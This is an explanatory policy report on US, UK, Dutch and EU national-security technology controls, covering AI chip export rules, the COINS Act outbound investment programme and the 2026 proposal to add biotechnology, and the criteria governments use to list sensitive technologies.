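# Extending national-security technology controls from computing to biotechnology and nuclear energy

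## What technology controls are and why computing became the model

A technology control is a law or rule that restricts, for reasons of national security, who may receive, fund, buy or share a technology. The United States has restricted nuclear materials and know-how since the 1940s. Since October 2022 the leading example has been the advanced computer chip. American firms need a government licence to sell the fastest AI processors to China, and since January 2025 American investors have been banned from making some investments in Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI companies and required to report others. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed adding biotechnology to the list of technology fields that the investment rules cover. Anyone extending such a list, or judging an extension, starts from rules that officials wrote with computing in mind.

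Most of the technologies at issue are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A processor that ranks videos for a social media company can also run simulations for a weapons laboratory. The newest US chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software behind online shopping and social media feeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, had to define that exemption by use because the same hardware can serve harmless and dangerous purposes.

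### Five instruments

An export control requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the design of AI chips, cannot ship its H200 processor to a customer in Beijing until the Commerce Department grants a licence.

An outbound investment rule bans, or requires notice of, investments by a country's own citizens and firms in listed technologies abroad, on the theory that investors bring contacts and expertise as well as money. These rules can cover small sums. In July 2026 the Treasury fined an American company $200,000 for failing to report a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics firm, according to ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). The US programme began with a 2023 executive order, and Congress wrote much of it into statute in December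 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act.

In the United States, an interagency committee called CFIUS screens inbound investment. It reviews a small subset of foreign investments, mostly mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreigner control of an American business. In 2019, for example, the Chinese company Kunlun agreed to sell the dating app Grindr after CFIUS objected to Kunlun's ownership of the app on security grounds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), CFIUS examines deals one by one, while the outbound programme has no such review. American investors must work out for themselves whether a deal abroad is banned, reportable or neither.

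The last two instruments are procurement bans and limits on data transfers. A procurement ban stops government bodies from buying from particular suppliers, as a 2018 US law did for telecommunications equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. A data-transfer limit controls the export of sensitive information. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has barred Americans from selling human genomic data in bulk to buyers in China and other "countries of concern", the term for countries that a control law names as its targets.

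A single company can run into all five. A Chinese gene-sequencing firm might need a US licence for a machine it wants to import, lose an American investor, face a CFIUS review when it tries to buy a laboratory in Boston, be unable to sell to federal agencies, and be legally barred from buying Americans' genomic data.

### Two purposes

Governments use technology controls for two purposes, which call for different evidence. One is non-proliferation, the effort to stop the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, restricts particular chemicals and their precursors. Because the goal is to keep anyone at all from obtaining these weapons, the rules have to cover a wide range of destinations, and a single diverted shipment can amount to failure.

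The other purpose is to slow a rival's general technological progress. The harm depends on how advanced the rival is relative to the country imposing the control, so a control can succeed despite some leakage if it keeps the rival some years behind. The drawbacks also differ, because most of the sales that a government blocks are ordinary commerce, and a rival that loses access has a reason to build its own supply.

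The official case for chip controls rests largely on the first kind of reasoning, but their scope fits the second better. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau cites weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, describes the rules since 2022 as an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power behind frontier AI, for civilian as well as military ends. The scope of the rules supports the law firm's reading. The licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it applies to a Chinese developer of hospital software as well as a missile designer. The exemption for recommender systems narrows this scope slightly.

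The difference between keeping a technology from everyone and holding back one country's industry matters for every later entry. An entry is an item on a control list, together with the wording and technical limits that decide what it covers. A limit strict enough to keep a pathogen out of everyone's hands would be poorly suited to holding back one country's drug industry, and the reverse is also true.

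### Why compute looked controllable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of why chips made a good control point, meaning a scarce input whose restriction limits what a user can do. The paper has nineteen authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. It was published sixteen months after the first broad chip controls, so it is partly an explanation of a policy already in force.

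Sastry and colleagues first argue that compute, the processing power developers use to train and run AI models, is important to AI, since regulators gain nothing by controlling an input that nobody needs. The amount used for notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Researchers have also found "scaling laws", regular relationships in which a model's basic performance improves as compute, data and model size increase. Sastry and colleagues then name four properties that make compute feasible to govern.

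**Detectability.** Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in one place, which is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues use the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon's cloud business had announced. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip machine, the cluster draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, storage and networking. Such sites can cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and a power allocation. However, an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and a satellite photograph of a building does not reveal what its computers are doing.

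Chips are **excludable**. To use one, a person must either possess it or rent time on it from someone who does, and the holder can cut the renter off. Two users also cannot run the same chip at full capacity at the same time. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict, because anyone who downloads a published paper can copy it again at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Because only the holder of a chip can exclude others, an exporting government controls access until the chip leaves the country and then depends on the foreign owner, which causes much of the later trouble with chip controls.

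**Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and measure their specifications, such as operations per second, memory and the speed of links to other chips, so they can set a threshold above which a control applies. They have no comparable measure of a research team's talent. The November 2026 rule sets the threshold for data centres at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of those operations. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s.

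**Supply chain concentration.** The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. With so few suppliers, foreign availability was low, meaning that a target country could not easily get an equivalent elsewhere or make it at home. These figures date from 2020 to 2023. Supply chain concentration is the most exposed to change of the four properties, because a rival can deliberately try to reduce it.

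Sastry and colleagues also rated the other ingredients of AI on the same four properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

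The ratings are Sastry and colleagues' judgements, not measurements, but only compute scores "high" on anything. They compare compute to uranium, which is also a physical thing that a state can count and guard.

They also acknowledge weaknesses. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so a threshold that is sensible today will become outdated. Some narrow models could be dangerous despite using little compute, which is a particular problem for non-proliferation. Controls also give their targets an incentive to smuggle, find legal workarounds, and develop substitutes.

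### US chip controls since October 2022

The Bureau issued its first broad controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment for China in October 2022 and revised them a year later. The revision changed the test for which chips need a licence, required notification for some chips just below the limit, and extended the licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, went much further. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of closed AI models, which are the numerical parameters that make up a trained system (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025).

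The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Its policy on chip sales to China moved back and forth. In April 2025 it halted exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the US limits, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In January 2026 it began to decide licence applications for the more powerful H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal (Baker McKenzie, 2026, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Applicants must show, among other things, that the chips have passed independent testing in the United States and that American buyers have enough supply. The supply condition protects domestic customers and has no obvious connection with weapons.

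Deliveries then lagged behind approvals. From December 2025 through May 2026 the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Yet in July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. One reason may be that China was admitting the chips only under its own case-by-case import licences, as James (2026) reported in August in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to October 25. In November it disclosed that it had stopped shipping them but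 gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Excludability had also become a problem for the rules. After the Diffusion Rule went unenforced, questions arose over whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences (Quartz, 2026). The Bureau responded on May 31, 2026 with guidance that the 2023 headquarters requirement still applied. A Chinese company could still rent American chips in a foreign data centre without importing or owning any.

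Under the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide computing power above the 12-million threshold to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already sells them that much has 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, though companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights. That entry was never enforced, and Sastry and colleagues had rated trained models poorly on detectability and quantifiability.

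For now, the Commerce Department decides which chips Chinese companies may buy, but Congress may soon narrow that discretion. In early December 2026, Senate and House leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The main one would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on December 8 and that the House could vote that week.

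## How a government adds a sector to an existing list

The chip bills before Congress in December 2026 would take discretion away from the Commerce Department. A year earlier, by contrast, Congress gave the Treasury Secretary discretion over outbound investment controls. In the previous defence bill, it set out a sector list of the technology fields these controls cover and let the Secretary add to it without a new statute. Ten months later, the Secretary used that power to propose adding biotechnology.

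The difficulty of adding a sector depends mostly on who has to agree. One American official can now add a sector to the outbound list after consulting committees that have no veto, whereas the European Union needed nearly two years of negotiation to agree on a common minimum for screening foreign investors. The effect of a listing also varies by country. In Britain, some buyers need the government's approval before a takeover, while the American programme can ban an investment outright.

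### From three sectors to six

President Biden issued the order behind the US programme, *Executive Order 14105* (Federal Register, 2023), in August 2023. He did so under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. The order named three areas: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and AI. The Treasury could decide which activities within those areas to restrict, but adding a fourth area would have required another presidential order.

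Even with the sectors settled, the Treasury took almost 17 months to turn the order into working rules. According to the Treasury's timeline, it published drafts, took comments, and issued a final rule that took effect on January 2, 2025. The rule bans investment in "prohibited" technologies and requires a report for investment in "notifiable" ones. The emergency behind the order lapses unless the president renews it each year, as President Trump did in August 2025.

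The COINS Act gave the programme a firmer legal base in December 2025 and raised the number of sectors from three to five. Congress added hypersonic systems (missiles and aircraft that manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound) and high-performance computing and supercomputing. Only hypersonics was wholly new to the list, because the Treasury's existing rule already banned some investments in Chinese supercomputers under the heading of semiconductors.

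On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed biotechnology as the sixth sector. *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), a reprint of the department's announcement, attributes the addition to the Secretary's power to go beyond the five sectors in the Act. In February 2025, President Trump's "America First Investment Policy" had already directed the Treasury to consider extending the restrictions to biotechnology, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

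Officials could learn almost nothing about American investment in Chinese biotechnology from the programme's own notifications. In its first 21 months the Treasury received about 100, all of them about semiconductors and AI, according to the proposed rule, the U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). In Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), Reva Goujon and Juliana Bouchaud write that they had expected the Treasury to make biotechnology notifiable first, so that it could learn about the risks, and to ban at most a few niches. The Treasury instead proposed a ban on work ranging from controlled toxins to medicines and biofuels.

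The proposal also widens sectors that are already on the list. The current rule bans an AI investment only if the system has certain uses or took more than a set amount of compute to train, and it requires investors to notify the government of some other AI investments. The proposal would ban Americans from investing in a covered Chinese company that develops any AI system (WilmerHale, *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments*, 2026). This change may affect more deals than adding hypersonics.

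### What the COINS Act lets the Treasury do

Under the Act, as codified in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, the Secretary may add any category of technology that would "enable" a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. This provision appears under both prohibited and notifiable technologies, so the Secretary also chooses the tier for each new sector.

The test is easy to meet because "enable" is a broad word. The Secretary does not have to find that a technology is mainly military, that American investors are contributing anything a Chinese company could not get elsewhere, or that a ban would slow anyone's progress. Shipbuilding and weather forecasting enable military capabilities. Nuclear energy would qualify with little dispute, since navies run submarines on reactors that have much in common with those in power stations.

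Congress used stricter language elsewhere in the Act, when it required annual reports on technologies that may pose an "acute threat" to national security. The power to add a sector does not depend on such a finding. According to Wiley's alert, the Treasury nevertheless described the risk from certain biotechnologies as acute, citing biological weapons, brain-computer interfaces, supply chains, and the growth of domestically made military and surveillance technology in countries of concern. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service had suggested that Congress ask whether the Treasury would establish a process and criteria for adding sectors. The definitions require a process but contain only the broad criterion.

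**Consultation.** The Secretary must consult five congressional committees: Financial Services, Foreign Affairs and Appropriations in the House, and Banking and Appropriations in the Senate. The committees can object or hold hearings, but the Secretary does not need their approval to add a sector. To overrule the Secretary, Congress would have to pass legislation, which the president could veto.

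**Notice and comment** is a firmer constraint. The Treasury must publish a draft, accept written comments from anyone, and consider them before it issues a final rule. The Act applies the ordinary federal rules on procedure and judicial review to additions, instead of the looser procedure that normally applies under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law into which Congress inserted the programme. An investor who believes that the Treasury ignored a serious objection can therefore challenge the rule in court. A judge would probably defer to the department on what threatens national security, but could still ask whether it had explained its decision.

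Under the U.S. Code, the Treasury has 450 days from December 18, 2025, or until March 13, 2027, to issue regulations. It published its proposal 308 days into that period. Comments were due by December 7, 2026, which leaves officials 96 days to read them, make changes and finish the rule.

That deadline applies to the whole programme. Congress did not require a sixth sector, so the Treasury could drop or postpone biotechnology and still comply. The deadline probably makes the addition more likely, because the department has to finish a large rule by March anyway, and keeping biotechnology in it takes less work than starting a separate proceeding later. But the deadline also leaves little time to redraft a broad entry if companies and researchers find problems with it.

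Under the Act, the Secretary also "should", to the extent practicable, minimise the cost of compliance and adopt "the least burdensome alternative that achieves regulatory objectives". This wording is too weak to block an addition by itself, but opponents of the biotechnology ban could use it to ask the Treasury why notification would not have been enough as a first step.

The whole Act expires on December 18, 2032, seven years after its enactment, under section 8505 of the U.S. Code's *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security* (2025). If the final rule takes effect in the spring of 2027, the biotechnology entry will last less than six years unless Congress renews the law. After the Act expires, a president could still use emergency powers to restrict outbound investment, as Biden did in 2023.

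The programme can also become stricter without adding a sector. Under the proposal, a deal that would otherwise be notifiable becomes prohibited if the Chinese company is on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of Chinese military companies or on a forthcoming government list of biotechnology companies of concern. The Treasury would have to seek comments on a new sector, but it would not need to issue a new rule for the investment ban to cover a company the Pentagon adds to the 1260H list.

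### The annual report to Congress

The Treasury must send Congress a report on the programme by June 18, 2027 and every year after. Under section 4583 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the report must identify additional technologies that the Secretary, in consultation with the Commerce Department and other agencies, has determined "may pose an acute threat to the national security of the United States" if a country of concern develops or acquires them. It must also explain why each one may do so.

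This is weaker than a duty to find new technologies, because the Secretary has nothing to identify without such a determination. The Secretary would still have to consult the committees and take public comments before adding a technology in the report to the sector list. But once the Treasury has told Congress that a technology may pose an acute threat, it will have trouble explaining why Americans can still invest in it.

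The chair and the ranking member (the most senior member of the minority party) of any of the five committees can also jointly require the Secretary to decide whether a technology may pose an acute threat and to explain the decision. If the answer is yes, the Secretary must recommend one of the two tiers. Requiring both parties to agree should filter out some requests, though hostility to Chinese technology has been one of the easier things for them to agree on.

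The Act has no equivalent procedure for taking a technology off the list, and committee leaders cannot make the Secretary reconsider one that is already listed. They could raise it at a hearing, and the Act requires annual testimony from both the Treasury and Commerce. The report must also describe any technologies removed from the prohibited category during the year, to the extent that they no longer pose an acute threat.

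Biotechnology reached the proposed list without any help from the report. The Treasury published its proposal eight months before the first one is due.

### Section 1758 and the slow route for export controls

Congress had tried a more deliberate method seven years earlier. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the Commerce Department's export licences, created a process for finding "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing controls had missed. The Act did not define either term, but emerging technologies are new ones whose uses are still unclear, while foundational technologies are more mature and support many other products.

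The Commerce Department works with other agencies, including the Defense, Energy and State Departments, to identify a technology to control. They must weigh factors such as the effect of controls on American research, and the public can comment. Commerce then writes the control, and the State Department proposes it to the international groups in which supplier countries coordinate their export rules. If Commerce needs to move faster, it may impose interim controls, for example by informing a particular exporter that it needs a licence, according to the statute's text on govinfo.

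In November 2018 the Commerce Department published a notice listing 14 categories of technology as candidates for control, including biotechnology, AI, microprocessors, advanced computing, quantum technology and hypersonics. Every sector on the Treasury's proposed 2026 list was therefore already under discussion eight years earlier. The notice asked the public how to define and identify the sensitive technologies in each category, but it did not impose any controls.

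By October 2020 Commerce had, by its own count, put 37 emerging technologies under control. These were specific items, not whole categories from the notice, and many came from agreements with other supplier countries. Commerce did not ask for comments on foundational technologies until August 2020. In June 2021 staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body created by Congress, argued that the department had failed to carry out its responsibilities under the Act.

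In May 2022, in a proposal to control four marine toxins, the Commerce Department stopped distinguishing between "emerging" and "foundational" technologies. Officials had found it hard to sort technologies into the two categories, and the sorting made no practical difference because the same process and kinds of control applied to both. From then on, the department called them all "Section 1758 technologies".

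Some of the delay came from the difficulty of turning a broad category into specific controls. A notice can use "biotechnology" as a heading, but an exporter needs to know whether a particular machine or piece of software requires a licence. Industry and universities had also warned Commerce against broad definitions that would cover ordinary research. From their point of view, the slow record was partly a success, because the department did not control whole fields before it understood them.

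The other explanation is that Commerce had a quicker route. Export rules are largely exempt from the notice-and-comment requirement that now applies to the Treasury's additions. Commerce issued both the October 2022 chip controls and the November 2026 remote-access rule as interim final rules, which an agency can put into effect before it has dealt with public comments. The most important technology controls of the period therefore did not depend on the process that Congress had designed for new technologies.

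### Inbound screening lists in Britain, the Netherlands and the EU

European governments designed most of their sector lists to screen inbound foreign investment. When a sector is listed, officials usually review each deal in it, and they approve most of them. An overly broad sector therefore does less damage than it would under the American outbound programme, which has no such review, and additions are easier to defend.

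The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires a buyer to get clearance before taking more than 25 per cent of a company that does specified work in any of 17 sectors. The Act took full effect in January 2022, and its list has included civil nuclear and synthetic biology from the start. Ministers change the list by drafting regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The government can also call in deals outside the 17 sectors if it suspects a national security risk, so a gap in the British list matters less than a gap in the American one.

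In July 2025 the government opened a consultation on revising the list. It proposed a new sector for water, and separate sectors for semiconductors and critical minerals. Existing sectors already covered much of the work on the last two, so water was the only new field. Ministers also planned to exempt some internal company reorganisations, which had required paperwork even though who ultimately controlled the business did not change.

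The Dutch investment screening law, known as the Vifo Act, has applied since June 2023. It covers providers of vital services, including nuclear power, and companies that work with sensitive technology. Parliament set the framework, but the government can extend the list of technologies by decree, without a new act. By 2025 it was preparing to add biotechnology, AI, advanced materials, nanotechnology, sensor and navigation technology, and nuclear technology for medical use.

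The EU began with a weaker arrangement. Its 2019 regulation on inbound investment listed biotechnology and nuclear technology among the factors governments could consider, but did not oblige any member state to screen investments. In January 2024 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in a common set of sectors. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2025 that would require every member state to screen investments in military and dual-use goods, in critical technologies such as AI, quantum technology and semiconductors, and in certain raw materials, infrastructure and financial businesses.

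The European Commission had wanted a longer list of technologies that included biotechnology. Governments that objected to a sector could bargain over it before the list took effect, but American investors and the five congressional committees cannot do this in the same way. A member state can still screen more sectors than the EU minimum requires, so the narrower deal does not stop the Dutch additions.

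| List | Who decides on a new sector | Main steps | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| US outbound order (2023) | President | New order, then Treasury regulations | Emergency needs yearly renewal |
| US outbound list under the COINS Act (2025) | Treasury Secretary | Consultation with five committees, public comment | December 2032 |
| US Section 1758 (2018) | Commerce, with other agencies | Joint review, public comment; interim controls possible | None |
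| UK inbound list (2021) | Ministers and Parliament | Draft regulations, vote in both Houses | None |
| Dutch inbound list (2023) | Government | Decree | None |
| EU inbound minimum (2025 deal) | European Parliament and member states | Commission proposal, then nearly two years of negotiation | None |

The president's route is in principle the easiest, since it needs only a declared emergency and a signature. The COINS Act route takes more steps but may produce more additions, because adding a sector no longer depends on getting the president's attention. Britain requires more formal consent than the United States, although Parliament very rarely rejects such regulations.

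### Whether lists grow more easily than they shrink

Critics of technology controls often argue that governments find it easier to add to a list than to remove anything from it. The sector lists fit that pattern so far. Congress added two sectors to the US outbound list and the Treasury has proposed a third, but neither has removed any. In its 2025 consultation, the British government proposed adding one field and dropping none. The Dutch government planned six additions and no removals.

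These counts are weak evidence, however. All three lists are less than five years old, and few of the technologies on them have had time to become ordinary. A count of sectors also includes relabeling, such as the separate heading for supercomputing, and misses changes in scope, such as the proposed ban on investment in all Chinese AI developers.

The design of the COINS Act is a better reason to expect the list to grow. The Secretary has an express power to add categories but no express power to delete any of the five that Congress wrote into the statute. Deleting one would probably take another act of Congress. The Secretary could shrink a sector almost to nothing by setting narrow technical limits, and could exempt small deals or whole categories of transaction in the national interest. Biotechnology would be easier to remove, because the Treasury would have added it by regulation and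 could remove it the same way.

Officials probably also have more incentive to keep a technology on the list than to remove it. An official who removes it too early may have to answer for a particular weapon that a rival later builds with it. If the official keeps it on the list too long, the harm is mostly investments that nobody made, which are hard to count or to blame on anyone.

Governments do remove entries from their lists when something prompts them to. A change of administration led to the removal of the unenforced entry on AI model weights. A statute's wording can also lead to a removal. The COINS Act names Venezuela as a country of concern only "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros". US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and Venezuela is not among the countries of concern in the Treasury's proposal, as Wiley's alert lists them, probably because of that condition. Under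 Section 1758, if other supplier countries have not adopted an American control after three years, officials may decide whether national security still justifies the United States keeping it alone.

The US Munitions List, the State Department's list of controlled military goods and services, is the best example of a list that both gains and loses items. The department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a rule that took effect that September, removed items that no longer warranted inclusion and added others that did. Items removed from the list often fall under the Commerce Department's export controls instead, so removal may loosen a control without ending it. The removed items were also individual items within existing categories, which are easier to remove than a whole sector.

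The department could use the same standard to add items to the list and to remove them. It explained in the Federal Register that it keeps an item on the list if the item provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage" or, in the case of weapons, has an inherently military function. It checks items against that standard using public feedback, reviews with other agencies, and monitoring of technological change. An item can fail this test once it no longer provides an advantage. The COINS Act instead requires that a technology "enables" military capabilities, which it will probably continue to do long after every army has it.

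## Criteria for deciding which technologies are sensitive

The COINS Act test, whether a technology "enables" certain capabilities, is one of the loosest that governments use to decide what belongs on a control list. The Commerce Department must consider three factors under Section 1758, the European Commission adopted three criteria in 2023, and the main international group for dual-use export controls has another set. Some of these criteria concern a technology's importance to security, while others concern whether restricting it would achieve anything, which is harder to establish and easier for officials to skip.

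### What officials have to consider

When identifying technologies under Section 1758, officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to apply these factors in its April 2023 *Request for Comments*, which proposed controls on automated peptide synthesizers. These laboratory machines link amino acids into chains, and drug researchers use them to make and screen candidate medicines. BIS was worried that they could also be used to make toxins, many of which are chains of amino acids. Established methods reliably produce chains of about 50 amino acids, and newer machines can exceed 100. Most of the protein toxins on the US control list are longer than 100, and the average is 300. The exceptions are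 conotoxins, found in cone snail venom, which are 10 to 100 amino acids long.

BIS had asked for views the previous September and received five comments. Commenters commonly complained that customers would buy from Europe, where the machines were unrestricted, and that American companies would lose their lead. They also pointed out that people can make toxins by hand and that most large-scale peptide production is manual. BIS disputed little of this. It agreed that the machines could make only the shorter toxins, but replied that the machines could already produce enough to kill people. It said it would seek matching controls from other countries and could act alone if necessary.

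Section 1758 requires officials to weigh the three factors, but a technology does not have to satisfy any of them. BIS could therefore propose the control without showing that European suppliers would stop selling. It expected about 40 licence applications a year, but that figure would understate the burden if American companies lost sales to European competitors before anyone applied for a licence.

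The COINS Act has no equivalent of these factors, and the law firm Steptoe notes that Congress left the technical and end-use limits to the Treasury. The Act's test includes surveillance among its capabilities, so it also covers technologies that have little to do with the battlefield, such as facial recognition software.

In October 2023, the European Commission set out three criteria in its *Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security*. The first is a technology's "enabling and transformative nature", meaning its potential to improve performance greatly or to change whole sectors. The second is the risk of "civil and military fusion", which covers technologies that could advance both civilian and military fields or that someone could use to undermine peace. The third is the risk that someone will use the technology to violate human rights. The first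 criterion is broad enough to include the shipping container and the electric motor, although the Commission called the criteria "narrowly defined".

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries, including the United States, Russia and most EU members but not China, that coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. It publishes its selection criteria in its *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018). A dual-use item has to be a major or key element of military capability to be a candidate at all. Members then consider four further points, which the *Wassenaar Arrangement* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists:

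- whether the item is available from countries outside the group
- whether members can effectively control its export
- whether they can write a clear and objective specification of it
- whether another international regime already controls it

The availability criterion counts only suppliers outside the group because members can agree to restrict their own. If BIS had applied it to peptide synthesizers, European competition would have been a reason to negotiate with European governments, and only suppliers in countries such as China would have been a reason to give up on controls. The criteria also consider whether another regime already controls an item, which is why most controlled pathogens and reactor parts are not on the Wassenaar lists. The Australia Group coordinates controls on chemical and biological items, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group does the same for nuclear items.

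### How biotechnology dropped off the EU's outbound list

The Commission attached a list of ten technology areas to its 2023 criteria. According to the *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas* (2023), biotechnology includes genetic modification, new genomic techniques, synthetic biology and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Energy technologies include nuclear fusion, reactors and enrichment, along with hydrogen, solar panels and batteries. The other areas are semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, digital and navigation technology, sensing, space and propulsion, robotics, and advanced materials.

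The list covers a large part of modern industry. The Commission wrote that governments might respond to a risk by promoting an industry, working with partner countries or protecting a technology, and that it was too early to choose, so being listed did not mean a technology would be restricted. It then selected semiconductors, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology for assessment by the end of 2023.

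The Commission made a weaker military case for biotechnology than for semiconductors. It said without qualification that semiconductors have civil and military uses. For biotechnology, it stressed farming, health care and food, and added that "some" biotechnologies, such as genetic engineering applied to pathogens, can have a military dimension, particularly when misused.

Biotechnology nevertheless stayed on the list for another year. In January 2024 the Commission published a white paper that proposed monitoring outbound investment in all four areas (Covington, *Outbound Investment Screening in the EU*, 2024). A year later it dropped biotechnology and recommended that member states review their companies' investments abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology (Cleary Gottlieb, *The EU Commission Urges Member States to Review Outbound Investments*, 2025).

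The Commission does not appear to have explained the omission publicly. It may have been following the American programme, which had taken effect two weeks earlier with the same three sectors. A European company with American investors would find matching lists easier to follow.

The recommendation's reasoning provides another explanation. White & Case's *EU Commission Recommends Review of Outbound Investments* quotes the Commission as saying that the risk is greatest for a "narrow set of technological advances" that can strengthen military and intelligence capabilities. A field in which only "some" techniques are militarily important does not fit that description well.

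Business opposition probably explains less. About 15 business associations responded to the white paper, and all of them opposed monitoring, according to Agence Europe's *Private sector united against controls on outward investments*. Because they objected to the whole scheme, their opposition does not explain why only biotechnology was dropped from the list, though it may have encouraged the Commission to shorten the list somewhere. In July 2024 the trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, assured companies that any new measure would be "targeted" (Agence Europe's *Valdis Dombrovskis advocates targeted approach to economic security*).

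The recommendation still covers some biology under its entry for AI, which includes generative systems trained largely on biological or genomic data or designed for use in biotechnology, according to the law firm Freshfields. The review therefore covers a European fund's purchase of a controlling stake in a Chinese company that builds protein-design models, but not its purchase of a Chinese vaccine factory.

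The outbound recommendation is not binding. Member states had until June 30, 2026 to report their findings, and the Commission was then to decide whether to propose anything further. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), which predates that deadline, found no details of any EU-wide screening mechanism.

The EU's rules on inbound investment treat biotechnology the same way. According to Baker McKenzie's *European Union*, the member states wanted those rules to concentrate on military and dual-use goods. The December 2025 deal on the rules became law in June 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386 on the screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026). The regulation leaves biotechnology and nuclear technology out of the fields that every member state must screen, and lists them only in an annex of areas "relevant to risk assessments".

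The regulation does cover parts of biotechnology and nuclear energy, because every member state must also screen investments in companies that make anything on the EU's dual-use export list, which includes some fermenters and reactor components. For these two fields, the EU relies on a list that engineers can check against a product's specifications rather than a heading such as "biotechnology".

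The Commission still considers biotechnology critical, but it has responded mainly by supporting European companies. In December 2025, *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025) confirmed that the Commission had assessed all four priority areas. It also named DNA sequencing platforms among the products through which foreign countries might obtain sensitive data. Two weeks later, the Commission proposed the *European Biotech Act* (2025), which calls biotechnology essential to the EU's economic security and aims to strengthen the European industry.

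### Whether a technology matters and whether a control would work

A technology can be vital to security and still be a poor candidate for control. Encryption is the standard example, because armies depend on it but anyone can download the methods. Other products would be easy to control but have no bearing on security. For example, one company might be the world's only source of a particular perfume ingredient, which would let its government cut off a rival overnight.

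The official tests divide up these two questions differently.

| Test | Does the technology matter for security? | Would a control change what a rival can do? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1758 | It must be essential to national security | Officials consider development abroad and effectiveness |
| COINS Act | It must enable one of four kinds of capability | No requirement |
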